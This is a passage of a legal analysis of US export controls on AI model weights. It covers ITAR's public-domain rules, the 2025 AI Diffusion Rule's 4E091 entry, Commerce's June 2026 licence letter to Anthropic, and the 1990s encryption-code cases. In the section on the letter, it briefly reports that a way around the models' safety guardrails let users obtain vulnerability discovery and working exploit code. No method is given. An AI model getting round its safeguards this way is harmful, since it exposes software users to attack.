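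The court did not decide when material from the internet is in the public domain, because the firm's complaint mentioned bookstores and libraries, and only its later declarations mentioned the internet. It also did not decide whether the ITAR's licensing scheme is constitutional. Since none of the firm's planned speech needed a licence, the court vacated Failla's judgment and dismissed the case as moot. Its reading of the rules still prevents the government from enforcing the licence requirement against Stagg for that speech. Failla's views on websites and libraries are not binding, but they remain the most detailed judicial treatment of the question.

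### Military weights on the open internet

Suppose an employee of the missile contractor posts the fine-tuned weights on a public model-hosting site without anyone's approval. Under the text of § 120.34, the weights are not in the public domain, because the site is not a listed channel and the general channel requires approval. *Stagg* does not change this result, because it removed the approval requirement only for information already available through one of the other channels.

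The employee's best argument is that the hosting site is a library. The site holds an organised collection that anyone can use, and some people in the field call such sites model libraries. But most of them let users upload files that no librarian or editor has chosen, and that lack of selection persuaded Failla not to count the internet as a whole as a library. A university library that selected the weights for its public digital collection would fit the word much better.

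If that happened, the weights could be in the public domain even though the employee had broken the law by releasing them. A separate dispute is whether somebody may put technical data into a listed channel without approval. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* treats the listed channels as permitted ways to make information public, with explicit State Department authorisation as an alternative. But in 2015 the State Department told people to get authorisation before publishing technical data or presenting it at a conference. *Stagg* concerned republication, so it did not settle this dispute. A developer of military weights who relied on the university's reading would be taking a serious risk.

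Someone in the United States who finds the weights online and downloads them has not exported anything if they share them with no foreign person. But reposting them on a public site is an export of technical data, on Failla's reading.

The 2015 proposal would have made such reposting a violation only if the person knew that the original release was unauthorised. The State Department added that it could put people on notice, after which they could no longer plead ignorance. That knowledge requirement was tied to the approval paragraph and was dropped with it, leaving the ordinary law of penalties. A criminal conviction requires a wilful violation and can bring up to 20 years in prison. The rule on civil penalties, which in 2020 reached about $1.18 million per violation, did not mention the violator's state of mind, and Leval expressly took no view on whether that matters. Nothing in § 120.34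 prevents the State Department from penalising an innocent reposter, though doing so would be awkward after it wrote that such a person needs no authorisation.

The stranger cannot avoid the licence requirement by altering the file. Even if the weights were in the public domain, further training that made the model better at answering questions about the missile would change their technical content, and the new weights would need their own licence. Quantizing the weights seems closer to changing a document's typeface than its content, though no court has considered the question.

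The table takes a weights file that somebody posts on an open website, with no limits on passing it on and no government approval.

| Question | Civilian or dual-use weights (EAR § 734.7) | Military weights (ITAR § 120.34) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the website count as a public channel? | Yes, the EAR list names public websites | Not by itself |
| Can an unlisted channel count? | Yes | Only with government approval |
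| Does the developer need approval to post? | Probably not | Yes |
| Does an unauthorised leak count? | Probably, once the file is widely available | No, unless the file also reaches a listed channel |
| May a stranger repost the file? | Yes, as far as this exclusion goes | Not without a licence, unless the file is also in a listed channel |

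## Has the United States controlled model weights before?

The United States has had an export control on model weights, but BIS never enforced it. From January 2025 to November 2026, the EAR contained an entry for the weights of the most heavily trained AI models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department also required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to two of its models, but it dropped the requirement 18 days later. Neither measure applied to weights that the public could download, because BIS left published weights out of the entry and Anthropic had never released the weights of the two models.

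### What the 2025 rule covered

The entry came from the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. It mainly concerned chips, but its new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the "parameters" (weights) of any model whose training took 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations.

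BIS used a simple network to explain how to count operations. Training it takes about six operations per parameter for each piece of data, two as the data passes forward through the network and four as the training program works backwards to adjust the weights. By that formula, a model with one trillion parameters reaches 10²⁶ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, the word fragments from which language models learn. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and cleaning the data did not.

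Developers often train one model on text that another has written, and BIS also had a rule for counting operations in these cases. If more than ten per cent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add to its total the operations used to generate the data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train the model itself. A developer that trained on an open-weight model's output could therefore leave that model's training out of the total.

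BIS used the number of training operations as a rough measure of a model's capability and acknowledged that better measures might appear. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations partly because the weights of models below it were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models, so controlling them "would be ineffective". Government experts expected models above the threshold to make dangerous activities considerably easier.

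The licence requirement applied to every destination because BIS thought that a single diversion could give a terrorist group, for example, permanent access to the model's full capabilities. Such a group could also remove the model's safeguards more easily than an ordinary user could. BIS planned to refuse most applications but normally approve those for 18 partners, including Canada, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in the United States or those 18 places could often receive weights abroad without a licence if they met security conditions, though not in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. Their employees were also exempt from the deemed-export requirement, so a French engineer at an AI company in California could have worked with the weights without a licence.

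The EAR can reach foreign-made items produced with US technology, so BIS also used a *foreign direct product rule* to cover weights that developers abroad trained on the advanced chips and servers already on the control list. A company in Abu Dhabi that used such chips to train an unpublished model above the threshold would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a Brazilian customer. It would still have needed one after fine-tuning the model on ordinary computers or quantizing the file.

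These controls did not affect people who used a model over the internet. BIS wrote that it was placing no new restrictions on applications or APIs, and it presented continued access through them as an advantage of controlling only where the weights were stored.

### Why BIS left open weights out

BIS gave a legal reason and several policy reasons for excluding open weights. The legal reason is in a note to 4E091, which says the entry does not control published parameters "in accordance with § 734.7", the EAR's definition of published material. If that was the basis, BIS could not have covered open weights without also changing the regulations' general exclusion for such material.

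The Bureau of Industry and Security gave its policy reasons in the preamble, which precedes the regulatory text. It wrote that it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups could use the weights to study safety, small companies could build specialised products such as translation tools, and governments and independent researchers could examine the models' risks.

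These reasons would allow BIS to decide differently later. The comparison with closed models could change as the technology does, and BIS said the government would keep monitoring open models and consider what to do if the risks grew. BIS also described its choice as allowing weights "to be published without a license", which suggests that officials thought they could have required a licence for publication, though the preamble does not explain how such a requirement would be consistent with § 734.7. The rule is therefore good evidence that officials saw no need to control open weights in January 2025, but much weaker evidence that they believed they had no power to do so.

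Under the exclusion, a developer planning to release a very large model could probably have posted the weights on a public website without a licence, even though BIS would likely have refused a licence to send the same file to a Singaporean cloud company before the release.

### A threshold that rose with open models

The 10²⁶ figure was only a minimum. A second note to 4E091 raised the threshold as open models improved, because BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one available for free.

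Under the note, the entry did not control a model that took fewer than *N* operations to train. *N* was the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the most capable published model, using the most efficient published methods. Capability was measured by a combination of widely used benchmarks. The effective threshold was therefore 10²⁶ operations or *N*, whichever was higher.

*N* could differ from the number of operations used to train the best published model. It would be lower if the developer had trained the model wastefully, and higher if the developer had used efficient methods that it kept secret. BIS added that *N* should not fall as training methods improved, so that exporters could rely on it. The note did not require the published model to be American, so a Chinese company could have freed American companies' closed models from the entry by releasing a powerful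 open model.

A private model derived from open weights was excluded from 4E091 unless its additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of *N*, whichever was higher. (The preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the control list itself has 2.5 × 10²⁵.) A derivative over this limit lost the exclusion, but it was controlled only if its total training, including the operations that had trained the original, reached the general threshold.

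Suppose the best published model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and its developer used the most efficient published methods. *N* is then 2 × 10²⁶, which becomes the general threshold, and the limit for derivatives is a quarter of that, 5 × 10²⁵. The entry would have treated unpublished models as follows:

| Unpublished model | Total operations | Controlled under 4E091? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model trained from scratch | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | No, the total is below *N* |
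| Closed model trained from scratch | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Best published model, with 4 × 10²⁵ of further training | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | No, the further training is within the derivative limit |
| Best published model, with 6 × 10²⁵ of further training | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Small published model (3 × 10²⁵), with 6 × 10²⁵ of further training | 9 × 10²⁵ | No, the total is below 10²⁶ |

The answers change if the best published model was trained inefficiently. If published methods could have produced an equally capable model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, the general threshold becomes 1.2 × 10²⁶ and the derivative limit becomes 3 × 10²⁵, so the entry also covers the first and third models in the table. If somebody later publishes a much better model, with an *N* of 6 × 10²⁶, all five models fall outside the entry.

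*N* would have been hard to calculate, because BIS did not name the benchmarks or explain how to combine them. An exporter could classify its own model using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask BIS for a ruling. The government abandoned the rule before anyone had to comply with the entry, so these methods were never tested in practice.

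### From non-enforcement to repeal

On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, calling the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The announcement also mentioned a rescission, and many readers assumed the rule was gone. The Harvard Law Review essay on the Anthropic order, for example, says that BIS rescinded it in May 2025.

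The rule was in fact still legally in effect, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked for the decision in November 2025, the law firm Pillsbury reports. GAO noted that one version of the press release said Commerce had "announced" a rescission and the other said it had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, and GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final.

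GAO reached a different conclusion about the decision not to enforce, finding that it was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted for review. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to Congress and GAO before it takes effect. Commerce argued that it had merely told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO disagreed because the instruction applied to every regulated company and was not a step in any pending procedure. GAO's decision, dated 12 May 2026, did not require Commerce to start enforcing 4E091. A company that sent covered weights abroad without a licence was therefore breaking a regulation that the government had said publicly it would not enforce, and Pillsbury wrote that companies had to make their own "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

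In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* formally rescinded the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule and confirmed that the government had never enforced them. Morrison Foerster confirms that the repeal removed 4E091 on 19 November, although BIS kept some of the 2025 provisions on chips. The foreign direct product rule for weights covered only 4E091 items, so it no longer applies to anything. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, but the removal is already in force.

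### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a private "is informed" letter instead of a published rule. Just Security reports that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China.

Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, according to Rozenshtein. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence for any export, reexport or transfer of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown cites public reports that a US company had warned senior officials about a way around the models' safety guardrails. Without the guardrails, users could get the models to find unknown software vulnerabilities and write working code to exploit them.

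The letter cited two legal grounds. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act and lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second, § 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific transactions in an item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

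The second ground was a poor fit for the order. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the letter also covered nationals of other countries, such as a Canadian lawyer or a Danish schoolteacher. Mayer Brown accepts that officials had some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services if the reports about the models' hacking abilities were right, but it calls a requirement this broad, on those grounds, "without precedent". The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

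Commerce could not easily have relied on 4E091 instead. The entry was still in the regulations in June 2026, but Commerce had promised not to enforce it. BIS had also written it to control copies of the weights and not API use, so it would not have supported an order against Anthropic's customers.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone the same day, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but exempted no one from the requirement for Fable 5. Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Public access to Fable 5 returned that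 day, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

### Is answering a prompt an export?

The letter treated a foreigner's use of the models as a transfer of the models. This view is easiest to defend for foreign Anthropic employees who worked directly with the weights, and the Harvard Law Review essay excludes them from its criticism. It is much harder to defend for customers, because they never receive the weights.

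Rozenshtein thought the government's authority "plausible" in an article published on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The essay in the Harvard Law Review was more sceptical, citing BIS's 2016 position that potential access to technology is not a release. It suggested that Commerce would probably reply with an argument about *distillation*, in which someone sends a model a huge number of prompts and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself had warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek were copying its models' abilities this way, so Commerce could argue that access eventually gives away the technology.

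The essay answers this with a comparison to software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an engineer can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to something like the source code. If that possibility does not count as a release, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation shouldn't either. The comparison is useful but limited, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports, and sending object code to France is still an export. For customers abroad, the better objection is that Anthropic sends them no copy of the model in any form.

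Another theory, which the essay credits to Rozenshtein, is that some of the model's answers are themselves technology. If a user in France asks how to make a controlled item and the model provides the necessary information, the company has plainly sent that information abroad. This theory avoids the difficulty about access, but it would justify controls only on particular answers, while the letter restricted whole models. Commerce did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone make.

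Anthropic's customers could also point to BIS's three earlier opinions on remote access. Mayer Brown also cites the Remote Access Security Act, a bill then before Congress that would authorise BIS to regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The firm sees the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not strong, because Congress had not passed the bill and its supporters may only have wanted to remove doubt. Even if enacted, the bill would not cover published weights, because they are not "subject to the EAR".

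The later conduct of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also gives Commerce's theory little support. In November 2026, BIS restricted remote use of advanced chips by requiring licences for chips going to certain data centres, rather than by declaring that renting time on a chip counts as exporting it.

A court nearly had to decide the question. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington, DC, on 23 June. Its developers included Canadians working from Canada, who could not do their jobs without the models. The company asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act (MLex,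 *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). The complaint also argued that the models and their output were "informational materials", a category that Congress has protected from some sanctions.

Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the restrictions, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company. The court therefore never ruled on whether hosted access is an export or whether Commerce had the authority to send the letter.

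Most of this dispute is irrelevant to open weights. Someone who downloads a weights file receives the whole model, so a government that wanted to control the transfer would not need to stretch the word "export" to cover it, but would face the difficulty that the file is public.

### Could a letter stop a planned release?

BIS could probably stop an American developer from releasing a model's weights, at least for a while, by sending a letter before the upload. The weights are subject to the EAR until they are uploaded, and § 744.22 requires nothing more of an item, so BIS would not have to bring back 4E091 first.

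In some respects the government would have a stronger case than it had against Anthropic. An upload gives away complete copies, so officials would not have to argue that answering a prompt is an export. They could also write a narrower order, because a licence requirement for China and Russia alone would block an ordinary public release, which people in those countries can download from the same page as everyone else. BIS would still have to show an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence services there would use the model. That would be easier to show for a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities than for one that mainly summarises documents.

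The developer's best reply under the EAR is to cite BIS's own FAQ on first publication, under which § 744.22 would not apply to the upload. BIS would answer that the weights are not yet published when the upload starts, and that a company can no longer claim to rely on general advice once officials have told it in writing to get a licence. The developer seems to have a slightly better argument while the FAQ remains in place.

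Citing § 4817 as well might not solve BIS's problem, because Commerce carries out its controls under the Export Control Reform Act through the EAR. Section 4817 might support amending the regulations, but officials would then need to amend them. The developer would also challenge the letter as a prior restraint.

A court might never rule on these arguments. Anthropic obeyed its letter within hours, and its customer's lawsuit lasted only about a week before the restrictions ended. An open-weight developer would have even more reason to wait. Postponing a launch is less disruptive than shutting down a service that customers already depend on, and a company that defies a letter by posting the weights cannot undo the violation if it later loses in court.

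Officials might be able to limit or delay a release just by asking, without sending a letter. On 26 June another AI developer launched its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and described this as a short-term step before wider release. Officials could ask an open-weight developer to do the same, or to postpone the upload while they test the model.

A letter would be much less useful against other holders of the weights, because it binds only the company that receives it. BIS would have to write separately to any partner that already had a copy, and a letter would not stop a French or Chinese laboratory from posting its own model from its own servers. The 2025 rule would have given BIS authority over some foreign models before publication because of the chips used to train them, but that authority ended with 4E091.

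The timing of a letter also matters more for an open-weight developer than it did for Anthropic, which could switch its models off when the letter came and back on when Commerce relented. If a letter arrived an hour after the upload, the weights would already be published, and § 744.22 would no longer apply to them.

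## What did the encryption cases decide about publishing code?

Since 1996, the EAR's exclusion for published software has had an exception for encryption. Three people who wanted to post or export encryption code challenged the government's controls. Their cases are the main US authority on whether officials may require an export licence before someone publishes software. No appeals court gave a final ruling on whether the licensing scheme was constitutional, partly because the government changed the rules in 1996 and 2000 while the cases were under way.

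### How published encryption stayed under control

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. US intelligence agencies depend on intercepting foreign communications, and officials worried that good encryption would help foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their messages. Until the end of 1996, the State Department therefore treated most encryption software as a munition. Category XIII(b) of the US Munitions List covered cryptographic software that could keep information secret, with exceptions for uses such as cash machines.

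Publishing cryptographic software did not exempt it from the ITAR, because the public-domain exclusion applied to technical data and the State Department had listed such software as a defense article in its own right.

In November 1996 President Clinton transferred non-military encryption to the Commerce Department through Executive Order 13026, and Commerce issued its new rules on 30 December. The EAR excluded published software, but Clinton directed Commerce to withhold that exclusion from encryption software, which was listed separately as ECCN 5D002. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997) explained, Commerce also withheld the exclusions for fundamental research and educational information. For this software alone, it defined "export" to include posting on a website that people abroad could reach, unless the person posting took adequate precautions to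 keep them out. Exporting the software required a licence for every country except Canada.

Officials justified the special treatment of encryption software by what it does. BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* still states that the software is controlled for its "functional capacity to encrypt information" and not for any ideas it may convey. Commerce left printed books of source code outside the EAR but reserved the right to control printed code that a scanner could easily read.

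### Snuffle and the licence demand

Daniel Bernstein designed an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley. It relied on a one-way hash function, a calculation that is easy to run forwards and very hard to reverse. The State Department controlled encryption software but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this was absurd because a programmer could easily turn one into the other, and he designed Snuffle partly to prove it. Its source code took up fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody supplied one.

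In June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether the export rules covered Snuffle, and in August the department told him that the code was a defense article. He asked again in 1993, listing five items separately, including his academic paper and instructions in English for programming a computer to use the method. The department replied in October that all five were defense articles.

Bernstein sued in February 1995. That June the State Department wrote that its decision had covered only the two source code files, and that the paper did not appear to be controlled. Until then, for about twenty months, he had held an official letter that seemed to require a licence to publish a mathematics paper.

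Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss Bernstein's case in April 1996. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, this was the first ruling that source code is speech under the First Amendment. That December, in *Bernstein vs. United States Department of State* (1996), Patel held that the ITAR's licensing of cryptographic software was an unconstitutional prior restraint. She wrote that Snuffle was protected "not because it enables encryption, but because it is itself speech".

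Clinton had moved encryption to Commerce a few weeks earlier, so Bernstein amended his complaint to challenge the EAR as well. Patel reached the same result in August 1997. She thought the new rules were in some ways harder on speech than the ITAR, because Commerce had singled out encryption from all other software. She also called the distinction between printed and electronic code "untenable". The government's lawyers had conceded in court that a person with some skill could turn the printed version into a working program in only slightly more time. The rule would therefore stop mainly the less skilled, while the foreigners who posed the greatest threat were the most likely to make the effort to convert the code.

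Bernstein also argued that an emergency-powers law protected his code. The statute behind the EAR had lapsed, and the President was keeping the regulations in force under that law, which does not let him restrict exports of "information or informational materials". Patel rejected the argument because the protection did not extend to items controlled under the lapsed statute, and she read that exception to include items that officials added to the control list later. Legion LegalTech raised a similar argument in 2026, although the EAR now rest on a different statute.

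Patel's injunction protected Bernstein and anybody else who wanted to use, discuss or publish Snuffle. She suspended it while the government appealed.

### The Ninth Circuit panel

In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld Patel's ruling by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, 1999).

The majority first had to decide whether Bernstein could challenge the licensing scheme as a whole (a facial challenge) without applying for a licence. The Supreme Court allows this if a scheme gives officials wide discretion over speech and is closely enough connected to expression. The scheme easily met the first condition, because officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and the regulations gave them no more specific test.

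The connection to expression was harder to establish. Judge Betty Fletcher relied on statements from cryptographers and programmers that they use source code to explain methods to one another, much as economists use graphs. Source code has to be exact, so it includes important details that an English description of an encryption method can leave out, and other researchers can compile it to test whether the method is secure. The government offered no evidence to the contrary.

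The government argued instead that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without telling the user anything. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until a compiler has translated it, and that programmers write it partly for other people to read. More importantly, she rejected the idea that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" cancels the protection that expression would otherwise have. She pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not let the government license speech.

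The government also compared the EAR to a building code, which a newspaper must obey when it builds a printing plant. Fletcher replied that a building permit gives officials only an occasional chance to punish a newspaper, while the encryption rules had officials review scientific writing regularly. Some people in the field were already censoring themselves. Software vendors had told the National Research Council that they had reason not to voice their complaints, since the same officials would decide their next applications.

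The majority then applied the safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland*. Under *Freedman*, the censor must decide within a short, fixed time, and a judge must promptly review the decision. The censor must also be the one to go to court and prove that the law allows the speech to be suppressed.

The majority found that the EAR lacked firm deadlines and judicial review. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but no deadline applied after a referral. The agency had to decide internal appeals only "within a reasonable time", and the regulations ruled out judicial review of the final decision. These two defects were enough to decide the case, so the majority did not rule on whether the government also had to go to court first.

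The reasoning leaves the government considerable room to restrict code. The majority objected to how officials made licensing decisions, and did not hold that the government could never restrict encryption code. A licensing scheme with clear criteria, firm deadlines and access to a judge might have survived. The majority also accepted that a prior restraint may be lawful if publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the nation, a test from the Pentagon Papers case. The government had not argued that Snuffle was that dangerous, but it might argue that another file is.

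The opinion is more helpful to publishers on the issue of foreign audiences. Fletcher wrote that a speaker's First Amendment rights include reaching a foreign audience, so it did not matter that the controls applied only to exports. Fletcher added that the government did not argue otherwise, "nor could it".

She limited the holding to encryption source code, as people in the field of cryptography use it. "We do not hold that all software is expressive," she wrote, and the majority expressed no view on object code, because Bernstein's case did not involve any. It also left open whether strict or intermediate scrutiny would apply to the rules. (The relief was broader than the reasoning. Patel's declaration that the rules could not be applied to Bernstein's publishing also covered object code, and the majority left it alone because separating the valid provisions would have meant rewriting the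 regulations line by line.)

Judge Myron Bright joined the opinion but thought the dissent had some merit, and suggested that the Supreme Court might want to take the case. The dissenter, Judge T.G. Nelson, thought that exporting encryption code was closer to conduct than to speech, because most people who download it want to protect their messages and have no interest in reading the code. Nelson would still have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work.

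The majority's view fits Snuffle well, since an incomplete four-page program is of little use except to people who read it. Nelson's argument is stronger for a finished encryption product, because very few users will read its code.

### An ending without a ruling

On 30 September 1999, less than five months after the panel issued its opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it and ordered a larger group of its judges to rehear the case (Hug, 1999).

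The rehearing never took place. In January 2000 Commerce loosened its rules to let people post most open source encryption code without a licence, as long as they notified the government. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Patel in April.

Bernstein continued his lawsuit because he thought the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002, Justice Department lawyer Tony Coppolino told Patel that the government would not enforce several parts of the rules, according to a Bernstein press release reproduced in *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003). Patel then ruled for the government without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse dates her ruling to July 2003 and reports that Bernstein lacked standing, meaning he had not shown the kind of injury needed to sue. Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, instead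 gives the ground as ripeness, meaning the dispute was not yet concrete enough to decide. McCullagh (2003) reported in October that the case was over.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, incorrectly writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein before the rehearing. The case continued for three more years against the Commerce Department's rules and ended in a judgment for the government.

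### The book and the diskette

Philip Karn's case tested the distinction between printed and electronic code. In February 1994, Karn asked the State Department whether it had jurisdiction over *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code for several encryption methods. The department replied within three weeks that it did not. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same source code, and the department classified it as a defense article.

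Karn sued over the State Department's decision to classify the diskette as a defense article, and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Richey (1996) held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing that decision, which left Karn's constitutional claims. Richey assumed that the First Amendment protected the code and its explanatory comments, but did not rule on code without comments, which he described as "merely a means of commanding a computer to perform a function".

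Richey applied intermediate scrutiny, using the test from the draft-card case, *United States v. O'Brien*. The government was trying to keep foreign intelligence targets from encrypting their communications, and Richey saw no sign that it objected to anything the code expressed. Karn argued that the restriction was pointless because foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey refused to consider this argument because, in his view, whether the spread of encryption products harmed the United States was a foreign policy judgement for the President.

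Richey also found the different treatment of the two formats rational, because Karn had conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort. The following year, Patel found nearly the same distinction irrational. Her reasoning is more persuasive as a matter of security, because a foreign intelligence service could pay someone to type in the printed code. But Richey was applying a very lenient test on this point, which required only a reasonable fit between the government's aim and its rule.

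Karn appealed, but the transfer to Commerce changed the rules while his case was pending too. In January 1997, the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the trial court in light of the new rules and did not decide the constitutional issues (*Philip R. Karn, Jr. v. U.S. Department of State*, 1997).

Karn then asked Commerce to classify the diskette. His lawyers pointed out that the same code had appeared in print worldwide and was already on the internet. The Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) replied with *Commodity Classification Request for Contents of Computer Diskette* (1997). It classified the diskette under 5D002, except for three programs that only calculated hashes, which were EAR99. It told Karn that "the public availability exclusion does not apply" to 5D002 software. The agency was therefore asserting control over a file that anyone could already download.

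### The law professor's website

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. He also worried that export rules might stop him from accepting foreign students, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs fell under 5D002. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but would need one for an electronic copy if it contained 5D002 software.

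The trial judge ruled against Junger in 1998, reasoning that most people export encryption source code to transfer its function rather than to communicate ideas. Junger appealed to the Sixth Circuit, which ruled in April 2000, after the Commerce Department had loosened the regulations.

In *Junger v. Daley*, Martin (2000) wrote for a unanimous court that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas about programming. Martin compared source code to a musical score, which the First Amendment also protects. Few people can read a score, but musicians use it to communicate.

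Martin thought that a program's function does not decide whether the program is protected, but does matter when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. He discussed intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that the harms it fears are real and that the regulation will materially reduce them. He said national security could outweigh the interest in speech, but the evidence so far did not show whether it did.

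Richey would not ask whether restricting files already in circulation still accomplished anything, but a judge who took Martin's standard seriously would have to. The government would then need to explain how a licence requirement reduces a harm when people abroad already have the code.

The Sixth Circuit sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether Junger could still challenge the amended rules. It did not strike down any regulation.

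### What binds a court today

Of the three cases, only *Junger* produced a binding appellate precedent, and it applies only to federal courts in the Sixth Circuit (Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee). Those courts must accept that the First Amendment protects computer source code. They probably do not have to apply intermediate scrutiny to export controls on it, because Martin wrote that no level of scrutiny could apply until the trial judge had decided whether Junger could bring his challenge.

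The 1999 *Bernstein* opinion no longer binds any court, even in California, where it was once the law of the circuit. A court may still adopt its reasoning if it finds it convincing. Patel's rulings are also only persuasive, because a trial judge's decision does not bind other judges. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* nevertheless calls her 1997 decision the leading case on encryption and the First Amendment.

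Richey's ruling for the government has the same limited force as Patel's rulings against it. The D.C. Circuit neither approved nor reversed Richey's decision, and the court's rules barred lawyers from citing its order as precedent because the order was unpublished.

A developer can therefore cite these cases for one binding holding, that source code is protected, and for a good deal of favourable but non-binding reasoning. None of the three cases produced a binding decision that the government needs *Freedman*'s safeguards before it can require an export licence for software.

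### What "code is speech" leaves out

As Rozenshtein argues, *Bernstein* supports the claim that something can be code and still be speech, which is more modest than the slogan "code is speech" that campaigners often use to sum up the case. The narrower claim does not settle whether the First Amendment protects a particular file, or whether the government is regulating what the file expresses or what it does.

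A developer can still lose after a court treats code as speech. Judge Richey assumed that Karn's code was protected and ruled for the government anyway. In 2001 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, cited *Bernstein* and held that the First Amendment applied to a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs, but it upheld an order against distributing the program.

Another difficulty is that Martin's reason for protecting source code could extend the First Amendment to almost any ordinary object or act. The law professor Orin Kerr, whom Rozenshtein quotes, made this objection using the example of a padlock. Somebody who has designed a new lock can explain it best by handing one over for the other person to take apart, so by Martin's reasoning the lock is an "expressive means" of exchanging ideas about the lock.

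The objection is a good one against the broad wording in *Junger*, but it is weaker against the majority opinion in *Bernstein*, which did not rely only on what source code could in principle teach. People do not usually discuss locks by sending each other locks, but the majority had evidence that cryptographers regularly publish and read source code as part of their scientific work.

Patel had suggested that object code was also protected, as another language, but the Ninth Circuit majority would not go that far without evidence that people use it to express ideas. Extending the majority's reasoning to model weights would require showing that researchers communicate through the weights themselves, which is harder than showing that they communicate through code.

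### From licences to notification

The January 2000 rule replaced the licence requirement for much open source code with a duty to notify. According to the Federal Register (2000), Commerce made the change partly to take account of the "open source" approach to software development. A programmer who posted qualifying source code had to send the government the code's internet address or a copy by the time of export, but did not need to wait for permission. At first the code stayed subject to the EAR under a standing licence exception, and programmers still could not knowingly send it to a few embargoed countries. Commerce later removed such code from the EAR.

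Section 734.7(b) of the Code of Federal Regulations currently keeps published encryption software classified under 5D002 subject to the EAR. It exempts published object code if the corresponding source code meets the conditions in § 742.15(b).

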